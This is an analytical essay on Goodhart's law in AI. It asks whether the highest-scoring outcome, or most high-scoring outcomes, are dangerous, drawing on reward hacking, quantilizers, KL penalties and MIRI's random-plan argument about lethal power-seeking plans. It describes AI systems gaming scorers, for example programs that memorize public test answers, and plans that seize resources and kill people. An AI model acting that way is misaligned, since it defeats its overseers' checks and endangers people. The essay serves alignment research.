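# Is the Highest-Scoring Outcome Dangerous, or Are Most High-Scoring Outcomes Dangerous? Maximizing and Sampling under Goodhart's Law

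## Two claims about high scores

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measurement tends to stop tracking what people care about once they use it to guide their decisions. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Most people now quote a 1997 version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers by the line of code. Paying programmers this way makes the number of lines an even worse guide to productivity.

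Goodhart's law affects machine learning because developers can rarely measure what they want directly. A person has to check an answer carefully to judge whether it is helpful or accurate. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the company's use of the usual workaround, which is to train a reward model to predict people's preferences and then optimize the language model against those predictions. According to a 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, high predicted reward tends to go with real quality early in training, but later the optimization reaches unfamiliar outputs where superficial features dominate the score.

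The usual wording of Goodhart's law could mean either that the single highest-scoring outcome is bad or that a typical high-scoring outcome is bad. Neither claim implies the other. The difference matters in practice because several methods for using an imperfect score pick an outcome that scores well instead of searching for the highest-scoring one, which is sensible only if most high-scoring outcomes are acceptable.

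### Scores, values and errors

The *proxy score*, U, is the measurable number that ranks the outcomes. The *true value*, V, is how good an outcome really is by the standard the designer cares about, and the *error*, X, is the difference between them, so that U = V + X. This is the notation of Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. (The literature is not consistent here. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use V for the proxy and U for the real thing.)

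Error in a score does harm only when it varies from one outcome to another, because selecting for a high U then selects partly for a high X. As Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a scorer that overrates every output by the same constant still ranks them all correctly. Even when the error varies, the harm can be mild. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who drafts basketball players on height alone. The team will play less well than its height suggests, but height is correlated with ability, so the team will probably still beat one picked at random. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, call this mild form regressional. They distinguish it from an extremal form, in which very high scores come from a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. An outcome can therefore be worse than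 its score suggests without being bad. From here on, an outcome counts as bad only if its true value is below the minimum the designer would accept.

The last ingredient is the *base distribution*, the source of candidates before any selection. It might be a record of what human workers did when given the task, or the outputs of a language model before it is trained against the score.

### The optimum claim and the typicality claim

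The *optimum claim* is that the outcome with the highest proxy score is bad. In symbols, if x* is the outcome that maximizes U, then V(x*) is below the line. Checking the claim requires only a set of options, their scores and their true values. It doesn't matter how likely anyone is to think of x*. A single bad option among a billion harmless ones makes the claim true if it has the highest score.

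The *typicality claim* is that most outcomes above a high proxy score are bad:

P(bad | U ≥ t) is close to 1,

where t is the threshold and P is a probability under some stated distribution. Without the distribution the formula has no meaning, since "most" has nothing to count. Philosophers of physics meet the same point when they ask what it means for the behaviour of a gas to be typical. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics*, or *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) in full, treats a statement as true "for most x" when its probability, under a suitable measure on the set, falls short of 1 by only a tiny amount. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) uses clovers: three leaves are typical because most members of the class of clovers have three, and the question "typical with respect to what?" always needs an answer.

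Counting every option once is also a choice of distribution (the uniform one), and its result depends on how the options are listed. Listing one exploit in ten thousand trivially different versions may make exploits the majority of high scorers without changing anything about the world.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, makes a typicality claim and specifies its distribution unusually carefully. Suppose we sample at random from all writable plans, weighted by length, and keep only those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal. The essay argues that the vast majority of these plans would kill everyone if carried out. A person can accept this and still hold that most successful plans a team of human engineers would draw up are harmless, because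 the two claims use different distributions.

### A million plans

Suppose a base distribution contains 1,000,000 equally likely plans. Nearly all are mediocre, some are excellent, and ten achieve nothing but get the maximum score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer.

| Plans | Number | Proxy score (U) | True value (V) | Error (X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Honest and excellent | 9,990 | 95 | 95 | 0 |
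| Exploits | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The optimum claim is true because the highest-scoring plan is an exploit. The typicality claim is false at t = 95. Of the 10,000 plans in the top 1% by score, 9,990 (99.9%) are honest, so a random draw from this group gives an exploit one time in a thousand. The scorer would also look excellent in any ordinary audit, because the correlation between score and true value across the million plans is above 0.99.

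Now suppose the two high-scoring groups are swapped, so that 9,990 exploits score 95 and ten honest plans score 100. The optimum claim is false because the best-scoring plans are honest, but the typicality claim is true because 99.9% of the top 1% are exploits. This could happen in a programming task with 100 tests, 95 of them public. A cheating program could memorize the expected answers to those 95 and fail the rest. If cheating programs far outnumber working ones, most high-scoring programs are cheats, and only those with a perfect score work.

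Whether the typicality claim is true depends on the threshold t as well as the distribution. In the original version, the claim is false at t = 95 and true at t = 100, where only exploits remain. As t approaches the maximum score, the typicality claim becomes the optimum claim, or a claim about all the outcomes tied for the highest score. "Optimizing harder" often means raising t.

Small published examples illustrate both cases. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a text generator with three possible outputs, which have probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The rare third output therefore has the highest score and the lowest quality. Yet, as with the million plans, sampling from the high-scoring outputs rarely produces the top scorer. Among outputs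 that score at least 0.62, it has a probability of only 2 in 51, about 4%.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that looks similar but has the opposite result. A base model nearly always gives a good output, but with a small probability ε it gives one of many bad outputs, and the automated judge mistakenly scores every bad output above the good one. If ε is 1%, a reviewer who checks fifty random outputs has about a 60% chance of seeing no bad ones, yet the top 1% by score are all bad. Bad outputs can therefore be very rare in the base distribution and still make up all of the high scorers. The share of high scorers that are bad depends on how common bad outputs are relative to honest ones with similar scores.

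Wahi keeps the base distribution fixed and changes the proxy. He has five outputs, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, and true rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. An output is bad if its true reward is under 0.5. The first proxy overrates the two rarest outputs, and 20% of samples scoring 0.8 or more are bad. The second gives the top score to the most common output, which has a true reward of 0, and about 76% of samples scoring 0.85 or more are bad. The optimum claim is true for both proxies, but the typicality claim is true only for the second, so a base distribution can only be trusted relative to a particular proxy.

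### Measuring the distance from the base distribution

Selection replaces the base distribution with a new one in which high scorers are more common. The standard gauge of how far the new distribution P has moved from the base distribution Q is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or *KL divergence*:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The calculation takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, then averages the logarithms, weighting each by its outcome's new probability. The result is in nats.

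Suppose the base distribution gives an honest answer 99% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time, and training changes this to 50–50. The exploit's probability has grown 50-fold, and ln 50 is 3.91. The honest answer's probability has shrunk to 0.505 of what it was, and ln 0.505 is −0.68. The KL divergence is the average of these two logarithms, weighted by the probabilities after training, which is 0.5 × 3.91 − 0.5 × 0.68, or about 1.61 nats. A shift from 1% exploits to 2% gives only 0.004 nats, although exploits become twice as common. The order of the arguments also matters, since going from a 50–50 base to 99% honest answers gives 0.64 nats.

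If selection simply restricts the draw to a subset of the base distribution, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that a base sample lands in that subset, as OpenAI notes. Drawing from the top 1% of the million plans therefore gives a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and drawing only from the ten exploits gives ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats.

The KL divergence is also 4.6 nats in the swapped version of the example, where the top 1% is almost all exploits. KL divergence measures how far a distribution has moved, regardless of whether the resulting outcomes are good.

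### What the sampling methods bet on

Three methods use a proxy score while staying near a base distribution, and each is a bet that the typicality claim is false there.

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. It draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by proxy score, so its chance of producing a bad outcome equals the share of bad outcomes in that fraction. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n candidates and keeps the highest scorer, which usually comes from roughly the top 1/n of the base distribution, so honest outcomes must be the majority near that level for the method to usually pick one. A *KL penalty* penalizes a model during training for its KL divergence from the base distribution. The ideal result, as Dandapanthula and colleagues write it, multiplies each outcome's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially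 with its score. Exploits stay rare only if they are rare enough in the base distribution that honest high-scoring outcomes still outweigh them after this change.

Demski and Garrabrant compare the quantilizer's situation to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random is very likely safe without inspecting any, while someone who optimizes as hard as possible may end up choosing only among rotten ones. The comparison assumes that most apples near the top of the ranking are good.

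The methods are therefore worth using only when the optimum claim is true and the typicality claim is false. If the best-scoring outcome is good, a designer who can find it should take it. In the swapped example, a maximizer picks an honest plan, while a quantilizer with q at 1% picks an exploit 99.9% of the time. If both claims are true, neither maximizing nor sampling from the top helps, and the designer needs a better scorer or a better source of candidates. Formal work suggests that the situation in which the methods help does arise, at least in theory. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a capable enough agent that maximizes a proxy will bring about catastrophe unless its designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. It also finds that, under certain conditions, some proxy exists for which an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities still improves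 on the present.

Even if most high-scoring outcomes are good, drawing one at random may still be too dangerous. The table puts the true value of an exploit at 0. If it were −1,000,000 instead, a draw from the top 1% would still be honest 99.9% of the time, but its average true value would be about −905. A designer who fears catastrophe therefore needs more than for the typicality claim to be false. Bad outcomes must also be rare enough to offset the damage each one does.

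Whether the bet is a good one for a real base distribution depends on three things. The first is how extreme the scorer's errors get and whether they are related to quality. Kwa and colleagues study the average true value of outcomes above a threshold, E[V | U ≥ t], as the threshold rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes from results of this kind that whether further selection helps, does nothing or does harm depends mainly on how thick the tail of the error is compared with the tail of the true goal. The second is what share of the high-scoring outcomes from that distribution are *false successes*, outcomes that score well without achieving the real goal. The third is how often selection happens. A risk of one in a thousand per draw is more serious for a system that draws at every step of a long task, or that trains on its own selected outputs and then selects again, than for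 one that draws once.

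## The case that the highest-scoring outcome is the danger

People who hold the optimum claim mostly assume a good scorer when they argue for it. Even if the scorer's errors are rare, or zero on average, a search for the highest score will tend to end at an outcome with a large error. The argument starts from a result in decision analysis that is unrelated to AI.

### The winner of a noisy comparison

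Suppose two options are equally good, and the estimate of each one's value is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, so neither estimate is biased. If someone picks the option with the higher estimate, that estimate will be too low only when both are too low. This happens 25% of the time if the errors are independent. The chosen estimate is 10 too high the other 75% of the time, which makes it 5 too high on average.

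Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*, and it gets worse as the number of options grows. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces figures for equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations with three options and by 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, gives a figure of about 2 standard deviations for thirty options.

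The proof is short. Let w be the option with the highest score and b the option that is truly best. Then

U(w) − V(w) ≥ U(w) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b).

The first step holds because b is at least as good as w, and the second because w scores at least as high as b. The winner's error is therefore never smaller than the error on the truly best option. If the scores are right on average, that error averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more.

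None of this makes the winner a bad choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, argues that the decision may be sound, and that the mistake is to believe the estimate that came with it. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which corrects the 2006 paper that named the effect, gives figures for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations (the original paper gave 0.22), yet the winner has the highest true value 73% of the time. Even if every wrong pick were the worst of the three, the average true value would be 0.46, compared with 0 for a random pick.

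Picking the highest score can lead to the wrong choice when some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten labelled boxes of gold coins. One box contains 50 coins, and its label is exact. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The highest of these labels reads 60, so someone who trusts the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

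The damage is greater if the noisy options are also much worse. Suppose five options have a true value of 10 and unbiased scores with a standard error of 2, while five others have a true value of −20 and unbiased scores with a standard error of 100. One of the bad five gets the highest score about 90% of the time, so choosing the top scorer gives an average true value of about −17, which is worse than the average of −5 from picking at random among the ten.

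Smith and Winkler propose combining each score with a prior expectation before ranking the options. This lowers high scores, and it lowers the noisiest ones most. With the right prior and the right noise levels, the optimizer's curse disappears. Ben-Haim questions where anyone would get them. If a designer underestimates the noise in the scores of some options, a wide search will favour those options.

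### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result *Goodhart's curse*, in which a powerful search for a high score U tends to end at an outcome where U exceeds the true value V. If the largest errors exceed the largest differences in true value, the errors determine which outcome scores highest. This can happen without any malice in the system, as long as it selects for high scores regardless of whether they come from true value or from error.

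Suppose the score counts smiles as a stand-in for happiness. A world of happy people would score well because it contains more smiles than the present one. But a world packed with microscopic smiling faces would score far higher and be worthless, since it would contain no happiness.

More research shrinks the error in an ordinary business decision, but Goodhart's curse can remain after any amount of research, because the error may lie in the definition of the goal. Suppose designers tell a system to pursue whatever human brains most want. While the system knows little about brains, it has reason to treat a person's protests as evidence about the target. Later it learns exactly how brains work, and the definition turns out to favour giving everyone heroin. The system is now certain about the target as defined, so the protests give it no new information, and the designers' mistake remains.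 A more capable system also searches more options, including ones that nobody considered when writing the definition.

People who think the highest-scoring outcome is dangerous therefore expect strong optimization to turn small errors in the score into large ones. But the highest-scoring outcome can still be the best one available when the score is imperfect, depending on the kind of error.

### Regressional and extremal errors

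Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional form of Goodhart's law by treating the score as the true value plus normally distributed noise. If the true values are also normal, with mean 0 and the same spread as the noise, an outcome that scores u has an expected true value of u/2. An outcome that scores 6 is then expected to fall short of its score by 3, compared with 1 for an outcome that scores 2, but its expected true value is also higher, at 3 instead of 1. Regressional error appears at every level of selection, and no inexact measure avoids it. By itself, it gives no reason to call the top scorer bad.

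The extremal form concerns the far end of the scale. It can arise when someone fits too simple a model to a limited range of cases. Suppose a drug's true benefit at dose s is s − s²/100, and a researcher who has tested only doses up to 5 adopts the proxy U = s. At a dose of 5, the proxy is off by 0.25. The true benefit peaks at a dose of 50, returns to zero at 100 and is −75 at 150, while the proxy keeps rising. Extremal failure can also come from a real change in the system. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which relates to height differently below the atmospheric boundary layer than above it.

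"Far" here means far from the cases in which someone checked the proxy, and an outcome can be that far away while still scoring well below the maximum. Manheim and Garrabrant's model also includes every state above a threshold, so even their extremal category can cover many more outcomes than the highest-scoring one.

Their two remaining categories don't depend on extreme scores. In the causal form, someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal, like a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything. In the adversarial form, other people respond to the measure for their own ends, as in the story of colonial subjects who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

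### What happens when a proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general reason to expect extremal failure. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only J of them, with J < L. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The model also assumes *complete optimization*, meaning that the robot keeps raising the proxy score until it approaches the highest feasible value, or without limit if there is no highest value.

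If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Otherwise, the robot could raise the score by reducing an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a mentioned one, so the state would not be final.

Whether that is terrible depends on how low the floors are. The main theorem gives conditions for disaster, and it applies to any level of true value, however low. It assumes that the feasible states at least that good always form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, complete optimization drives the true value to that level or below. This holds for any choice of mentioned attributes and any method of optimizing them.

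Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimizes the proxy, the true value rises at first, then falls.

The same formulas give a rough idea of when the harm occurs. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, no attribute can go below 0, and the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first.

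| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

On this path, the proxy reaches 99% of its maximum before people become worse off than they were at the start. The theorem concerns only the last row, because it assumes complete optimization.

Stopping early isn't automatically safe, though. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a worst-case robot that sacrifices much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score. The best policy is to switch that robot off immediately. They guarantee early improvement only by assuming that the robot wastes nothing and that the proxy covers the attributes to which the person's welfare is currently most sensitive. Even then the guarantee is local, so the person has to keep revising the proxy as the world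 changes.

### How often true reward fell in small environments

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in simulated environments. Some were grids that an agent had to cross, including one with a cliff it could slip over. Others had random transitions between states or were structured as branching trees. The researchers drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make proxies at different distances from the true one.

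The experiments measured optimization pressure by how little randomness remained in the agent's behaviour. One method gave the agent a bonus for varied actions and then reduced it. The other made the agent more likely to choose better-scoring actions as the pressure rose. At the lowest pressures the agent acted almost at random, and at full pressure it maximized the proxy. An experiment counted as a case of Goodhart's law if the true reward was lower at full pressure than at some weaker pressure.

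That happened in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. In the other four-fifths, maximizing the proxy did no worse than stopping sooner. The count included even tiny drops, so 19.3% isn't the rate at which maximizing led to something bad. The experiments also used toy environments, and random blends of rewards are a poor guide to the proxies that designers actually write. The study is best read as early evidence that the pattern is common but not universal.

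Its geometric explanation is more general. The achievable behaviours form a many-sided solid, and maximizing a reward means moving to one of its corners. A proxy that points in nearly the right direction leads to the right corner. If the proxy is off by more than a critical angle, it leads to a different corner, although the true reward may still rise at first. Karwowski and colleagues used this to derive an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the drop in true reward.

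### From a bad optimum to bad behaviour

A bad highest-scoring outcome does harm only if a system reaches it. The argument therefore also assumes that the system chooses by maximizing some evaluation, and that its search is strong enough to find outcomes where the evaluation fails.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the first. He accepts that searching all possible plans for the one an evaluator rates highest would turn up plans that fool the evaluator, and he thinks a smarter evaluator is unlikely to help. But he argues that capable agents needn't work this way, and that people don't. A student who cares about working hard might notice that her friends are distracting her, think of two or three ways to leave, and take one that seems good. She uses her judgement to compare these plans without searching all possible plans for the one it would rate highest. Someone could still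 trick her with a misleading plan, but she has no motive to look for one. Turner also distinguishes rewarding a system during training from building one that pursues reward. Training on a score changes how a system behaves, but it may or may not produce an agent that tries to raise the score.

One answer is that training or earlier thought may have selected the two or three plans from a huge space of possibilities. In that case, much of the optimization happened before the final comparison, and a short list offers no protection.

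Another argument is that stronger search moves towards the optimum. This is clearly true of random search. Drawing 100 plans from the million-plan example gives about a 0.1% chance of finding an exploit, and drawing 100,000 gives about a 63% chance. A system that understands its scorer may need far fewer attempts, since it can work out where the flaw is. A finite search can therefore still be dangerous, and the danger depends on how the system comes up with candidates as well as how many it considers.

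Critics of milder methods add that weaker search reduces the bias towards overrated outcomes without removing it, but the remaining bias can be too small to push the result below the minimum a designer would accept. If errors are normally distributed, choosing the higher-scoring of two equally good options overestimates its value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, and nobody concludes that choosing between two options is dangerous. For a million options, the average overestimate is still only about 4.9 standard deviations, though it grows much faster if errors are heavy-tailed. The critics' objection is stronger for a superintelligent system, where even a small remaining error might be harmful, than for systems in general.

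Turner's objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that the highest-scoring outcome is dangerous, but it weakens the inference from that claim to the danger of a particular system. The inference is strong for a system that explicitly maximizes a fixed score over a vast range of options, but if a system generates a few candidates from a familiar source, the inference needs separate evidence about those candidates.

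### What a bad optimum implies about a random high scorer

The optimum claim does put a lower limit on how many high scorers are bad. If x* is the highest-scoring outcome and it is bad, then for any threshold t that it meets,

P(bad | U ≥ t) ≥ P(x*) / P(U ≥ t),

where P is the probability under the base distribution. The limit is often close to zero. If the base distribution never produces x*, it is exactly zero.

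In the earlier example with unequal noise, good options had a true value of 10 and a standard error of 2, while bad ones had a true value of −20 and a standard error of 100. If there were a very large pool of these options instead of ten, the highest scorer would almost certainly be bad, whether bad options made up half the pool or one in a hundred.

| Threshold | Share of high scorers that are bad (half the pool bad) | Share of high scorers that are bad (1% of the pool bad) |
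|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 70% | 2% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

In the second pool, about 16% of options score at least 12, and a random draw from those is good 98% of the time. Only about 0.3% score at least 20, and almost all of those are bad. So a bad optimum doesn't by itself mean that a random high-scoring option is dangerous.

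## The case that most high-scoring outcomes are dangerous

The claim that most high-scoring outcomes are dangerous therefore needs its own argument. Rob Bensinger gave one in the 2023 MIRI essay where he imagines sampling plans at random.

### The random-plan argument

Bensinger defines a plan as a sequence of actions, including thoughts and written outputs, that pushes the world into some hard-to-reach state. His example is a world with fast whole-brain emulation, software that reproduces a working human brain at high speed. He imagines drawing a plan at random, weighted by length and written in any existing formal language, and knowing only that it would produce whole-brain emulation. He argues that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

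He gives no formula for the weights, but commenters took him to mean that shorter plans are more likely. The usual rule halves a plan's probability for every extra bit of length. Some rule of this kind is unavoidable because no distribution can make all of the infinitely many writable plans equally likely.

The proxy score here is 1 if the plan would work and 0 if it wouldn't, so it doesn't measure whether anyone survives. Bensinger gives several reasons to expect plans that work to be dangerous. The task is so hard that completing it will usually require building up knowledge and technology that can also be used for many other dangerous things. Plans with almost any goal are also more likely to work if they gather resources and remove threats, a pattern known as *instrumental convergence*. Human bodies, food, water and air are resources, and humans are a threat because they could build a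 rival AI.

Bayes' rule separates two parts of the argument. If a lethal plan is one that would kill everyone, then

P(lethal | works) / P(safe | works) = [P(lethal) / P(safe)] × [P(works | lethal) / P(works | safe)].

The first ratio on the right depends on the weights, not on which plans work. The second compares how often lethal plans succeed with how often safe plans do. Instrumental convergence is a reason to think the second ratio is large, but it doesn't determine the first.

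The blogger Raemon gives an earlier version of the argument in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which paraphrases a conversation with John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He expects most of the workable ones to acquire resources in ways hostile to human values. His reason, which concerns the first ratio, is that goal-directed planning takes few bits to describe and human values take many, so plans that respect those values are rarer.

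### Why sampling doesn't answer it

In this argument, all the working plans have the same score and the button carries out one of them at random, so it doesn't maximize anything. A quantilizer would make the same draw if its base distribution were length-weighted plans and q were the fraction that work. Best-of-n sampling would too, once n was large enough to include a working plan. If Bensinger is right about these plans, replacing a maximizer with a sampler does not reduce the danger.

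Bensinger says the danger is in the task, not in some special feature of agents. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to this point in an early draft of the MIRI essay, because his concern is agents that try to achieve goals. Bensinger prefers to talk about plans because people who picture a dangerous agent are tempted to think they can cage it, or let it recommend plans without acting on them. Neither precaution helps if people then carry out a lethal plan themselves.

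Reading the plan first may not help much either. Nate Soares of MIRI, replying to Raemon, argues that a complete plan for a hard task is usually too big to write down. A biologist, for example, can't list in advance what to do after every possible experimental result. A practical plan instead includes a reasoner and an instruction such as "do some science and digest the results". Anyone checking whether the plan is safe must then judge the reasoner as well as the text. Soares allows that curing cancer might not require such a plan, since fast trial and error could be enough.

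### Are lethal plans shorter?

One commenter on the MIRI essay doubted that length weighting favours lethal plans. A plan to take over the world might succeed more often, but it might also be longer.

Extra length can make a plan much less probable. Suppose each safe plan has one lethal version, with 20 extra bits of instructions for seizing resources. Those bits divide the lethal version's probability by about a million. Lethal versions would then make up half of the working plans only if they worked about a million times as often as the safe ones.

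Wentworth's point about human values supports the opposite conclusion. If a plan needs 20 extra bits to spare people, the factor of a million favours the lethal plans. But some plans, such as a list of legal chess moves, are harmless without describing human values. A plan to cover most of the planet in computers would probably have to describe them to be harmless. Bensinger's argument is therefore more convincing for tasks that can't be done without affecting the things people need.

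Another commenter accepted the conclusion for a different reason. He expected most short successful plans to amount to "run this sketchy program and do what it says", where the program creates an extremely capable AI. He therefore called the argument mostly circular and doubted that such strange plans are a good guide to real AI systems. Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the explanation of how a random plan destroys the world.

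That reply answers the charge of circularity, but the source of the danger still matters in practice. Designers could remove much of the danger by excluding plans that contain mysterious programs if it comes mainly from those programs, but not if it comes from the resources that the task requires. The commenter's version also gives less independent support for the view that advanced AI is dangerous, since it relies on the AI inside the plan being dangerous.

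### The same plans under different weights

Suppose only 101 plans would achieve some goal. One is a lethal shortcut that hands the job to a powerful AI nobody understands, and it takes 20 bits to write. The other 100 are careful engineering projects that harm nobody and take 30 bits each. A team of human engineers would propose the shortcut 0.1% of the time and one of the careful plans 2% of the time. Their other proposals would fail.

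| Weighting | Shortcut | All careful plans | Lethal share of working plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every plan equal | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Probability halves with each extra bit | 1,024 | 100 | 91% |
| Engineers' proposals | 0.1% | 2% | 5% |

The two middle columns give the weights, which matter only relative to each other within a row. The plans and their consequences are the same throughout, but under two of the weightings most working plans are safe, and under the other most are lethal.

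The result also depends on the choice of language. If a language has a short term for standard engineering practice, the careful plans might take 22 bits instead of 30, and the lethal share under length weighting would fall from 91% to about 4%. Bensinger says that his claim holds for any existing formal language, so he is assuming that none of them would reverse the result.

Some mathematical work on instrumental convergence counts goals instead of plans. Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in certain environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign four different rewards to the four outcomes in every possible order, the highest reward requires staying on in three-quarters of the orderings. This calculation weights every ordering equally, but training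 needn't produce goals in those proportions. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, sets out five challenges to theorems of this kind.

### Does training resemble random sampling?

No developer samples length-weighted plans from a formal language. To apply his argument to real systems, Bensinger adds the premise that current machine learning is on track to produce things more like random plans than like the plans of a civilization of human geniuses. He concedes in a footnote that neither comparison is a particularly good approximation.

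Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, disputed this premise in his reply to the draft. Developers train neural networks by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's internal settings to reduce its errors. Pope said this is nothing like picking at random from all the settings with low error. He added that human plans also come from a search process that was itself the product of search, yet they don't look random. He took this as evidence against expecting such processes to produce random-looking plans.

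A defender of the essay answered that training is still random sampling, only with a different bias. Pope replied that anyone can describe any training process this way. Someone arguing for doom therefore has to state which bias they assume and how it differs from the bias in human learning.

The commenter dxu asked why anyone needed to describe the difference. dxu thought an AI system whose bias differs from ours in some arbitrary way is unlikely to produce the kinds of plans we do. Pope pointed out that people's biases also differ without making them all deeply hostile to one another, and that training on human data makes a network's biases somewhat more human.

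dxu's argument needs safe plans to be rare under almost every bias except the human one. But "almost every" raises the same problem again, since it requires a weighting over possible biases. Pope's examples show that a difference alone isn't enough, but they don't show that AI systems are similar enough to people to be safe. He described the evidence as pointing both ways, with a small or moderate advantage for his side and unclear implications for alignment.

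### Human-like plans for superhuman tasks

Even if a language model's plans resemble human ones, that resemblance may not extend to plans that succeed at something no human has done. Bensinger argues that people trust ordinary plans because the plans are weak or the people making them have human psychology. He says AI systems don't share that psychology and won't stay weak. He also thinks a system good enough at imitation to build whole-brain emulation would probably not work like a human inside.

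One commenter proposed asking an AI system how a human would do the task instead of asking for any plan that works. The commenter argued that this gives a very different set of plans, so Bensinger would need to show that those are dangerous too. But there are no records of humans building whole-brain emulation, so the system would have to extrapolate.

Conditioning on success can also change a human-like distribution drastically. Suppose that, whatever the task, one in ten million of an AI system's plans is a lethal shortcut that would work. If one in ten of its plans is safe and works, only about one working plan in a million is lethal. On a harder task, where only one plan in a billion is safe and works, the shortcut is just as common but makes up 99% of working plans.

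Bensinger can thus reach his conclusion without assuming that AI systems plan at random, but he must assume that the shortcut works as often on hard tasks as on easy ones. That is plausible if the shortcut is to build a stronger AI that could do many things. If a lethal plan for whole-brain emulation is as hard to find as a safe one, the lethal share can stay low. Someone who drew only a thousand plans for the harder task would have a 0.01% chance of finding one that worked, so the danger requires a much longer search or a more capable planner.

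### Which tasks are hard enough?

In his reply to Raemon's post, Ngo asks where the argument starts to apply. He replaces "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument's wording fits each task equally well, but it is clearly wrong about chess, since people have safely built programs that beat grandmasters. Ngo grants that it might be right about taking over the galaxy, but asks why curing cancer should be more like that than like winning at chess.

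Some commenters answered that danger depends on how difficult a task is and how closely it involves the real world. Ngo asked why the threshold for danger shouldn't be at tasks half or ten times as difficult. One commenter admitted that nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, but thought that outcompeting established companies with a real product would exceed it, because a system that can outwit competitors is close to being able to outwit people in general.

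The chess example also shows that designers can change the distribution by limiting which actions a program considers. If we sampled from every real-world plan for winning a chess game, many might involve drugging or blackmailing the opponent. A chess program considers only legal moves, so it can't propose such plans. Designers can do the same for other tasks if they can describe a set of actions that is both safe and large enough to contain a solution. For tasks that require acting freely in the world, nobody has shown how to do this in general.

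### Can people check the plans?

Another critic objected to the button on the grounds that people have carried out many ambitious plans without killing everyone. The scientists who built the atomic bomb, for example, first checked that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The critic argued that science without reviews would be dangerous because it would lack what makes human science safe.

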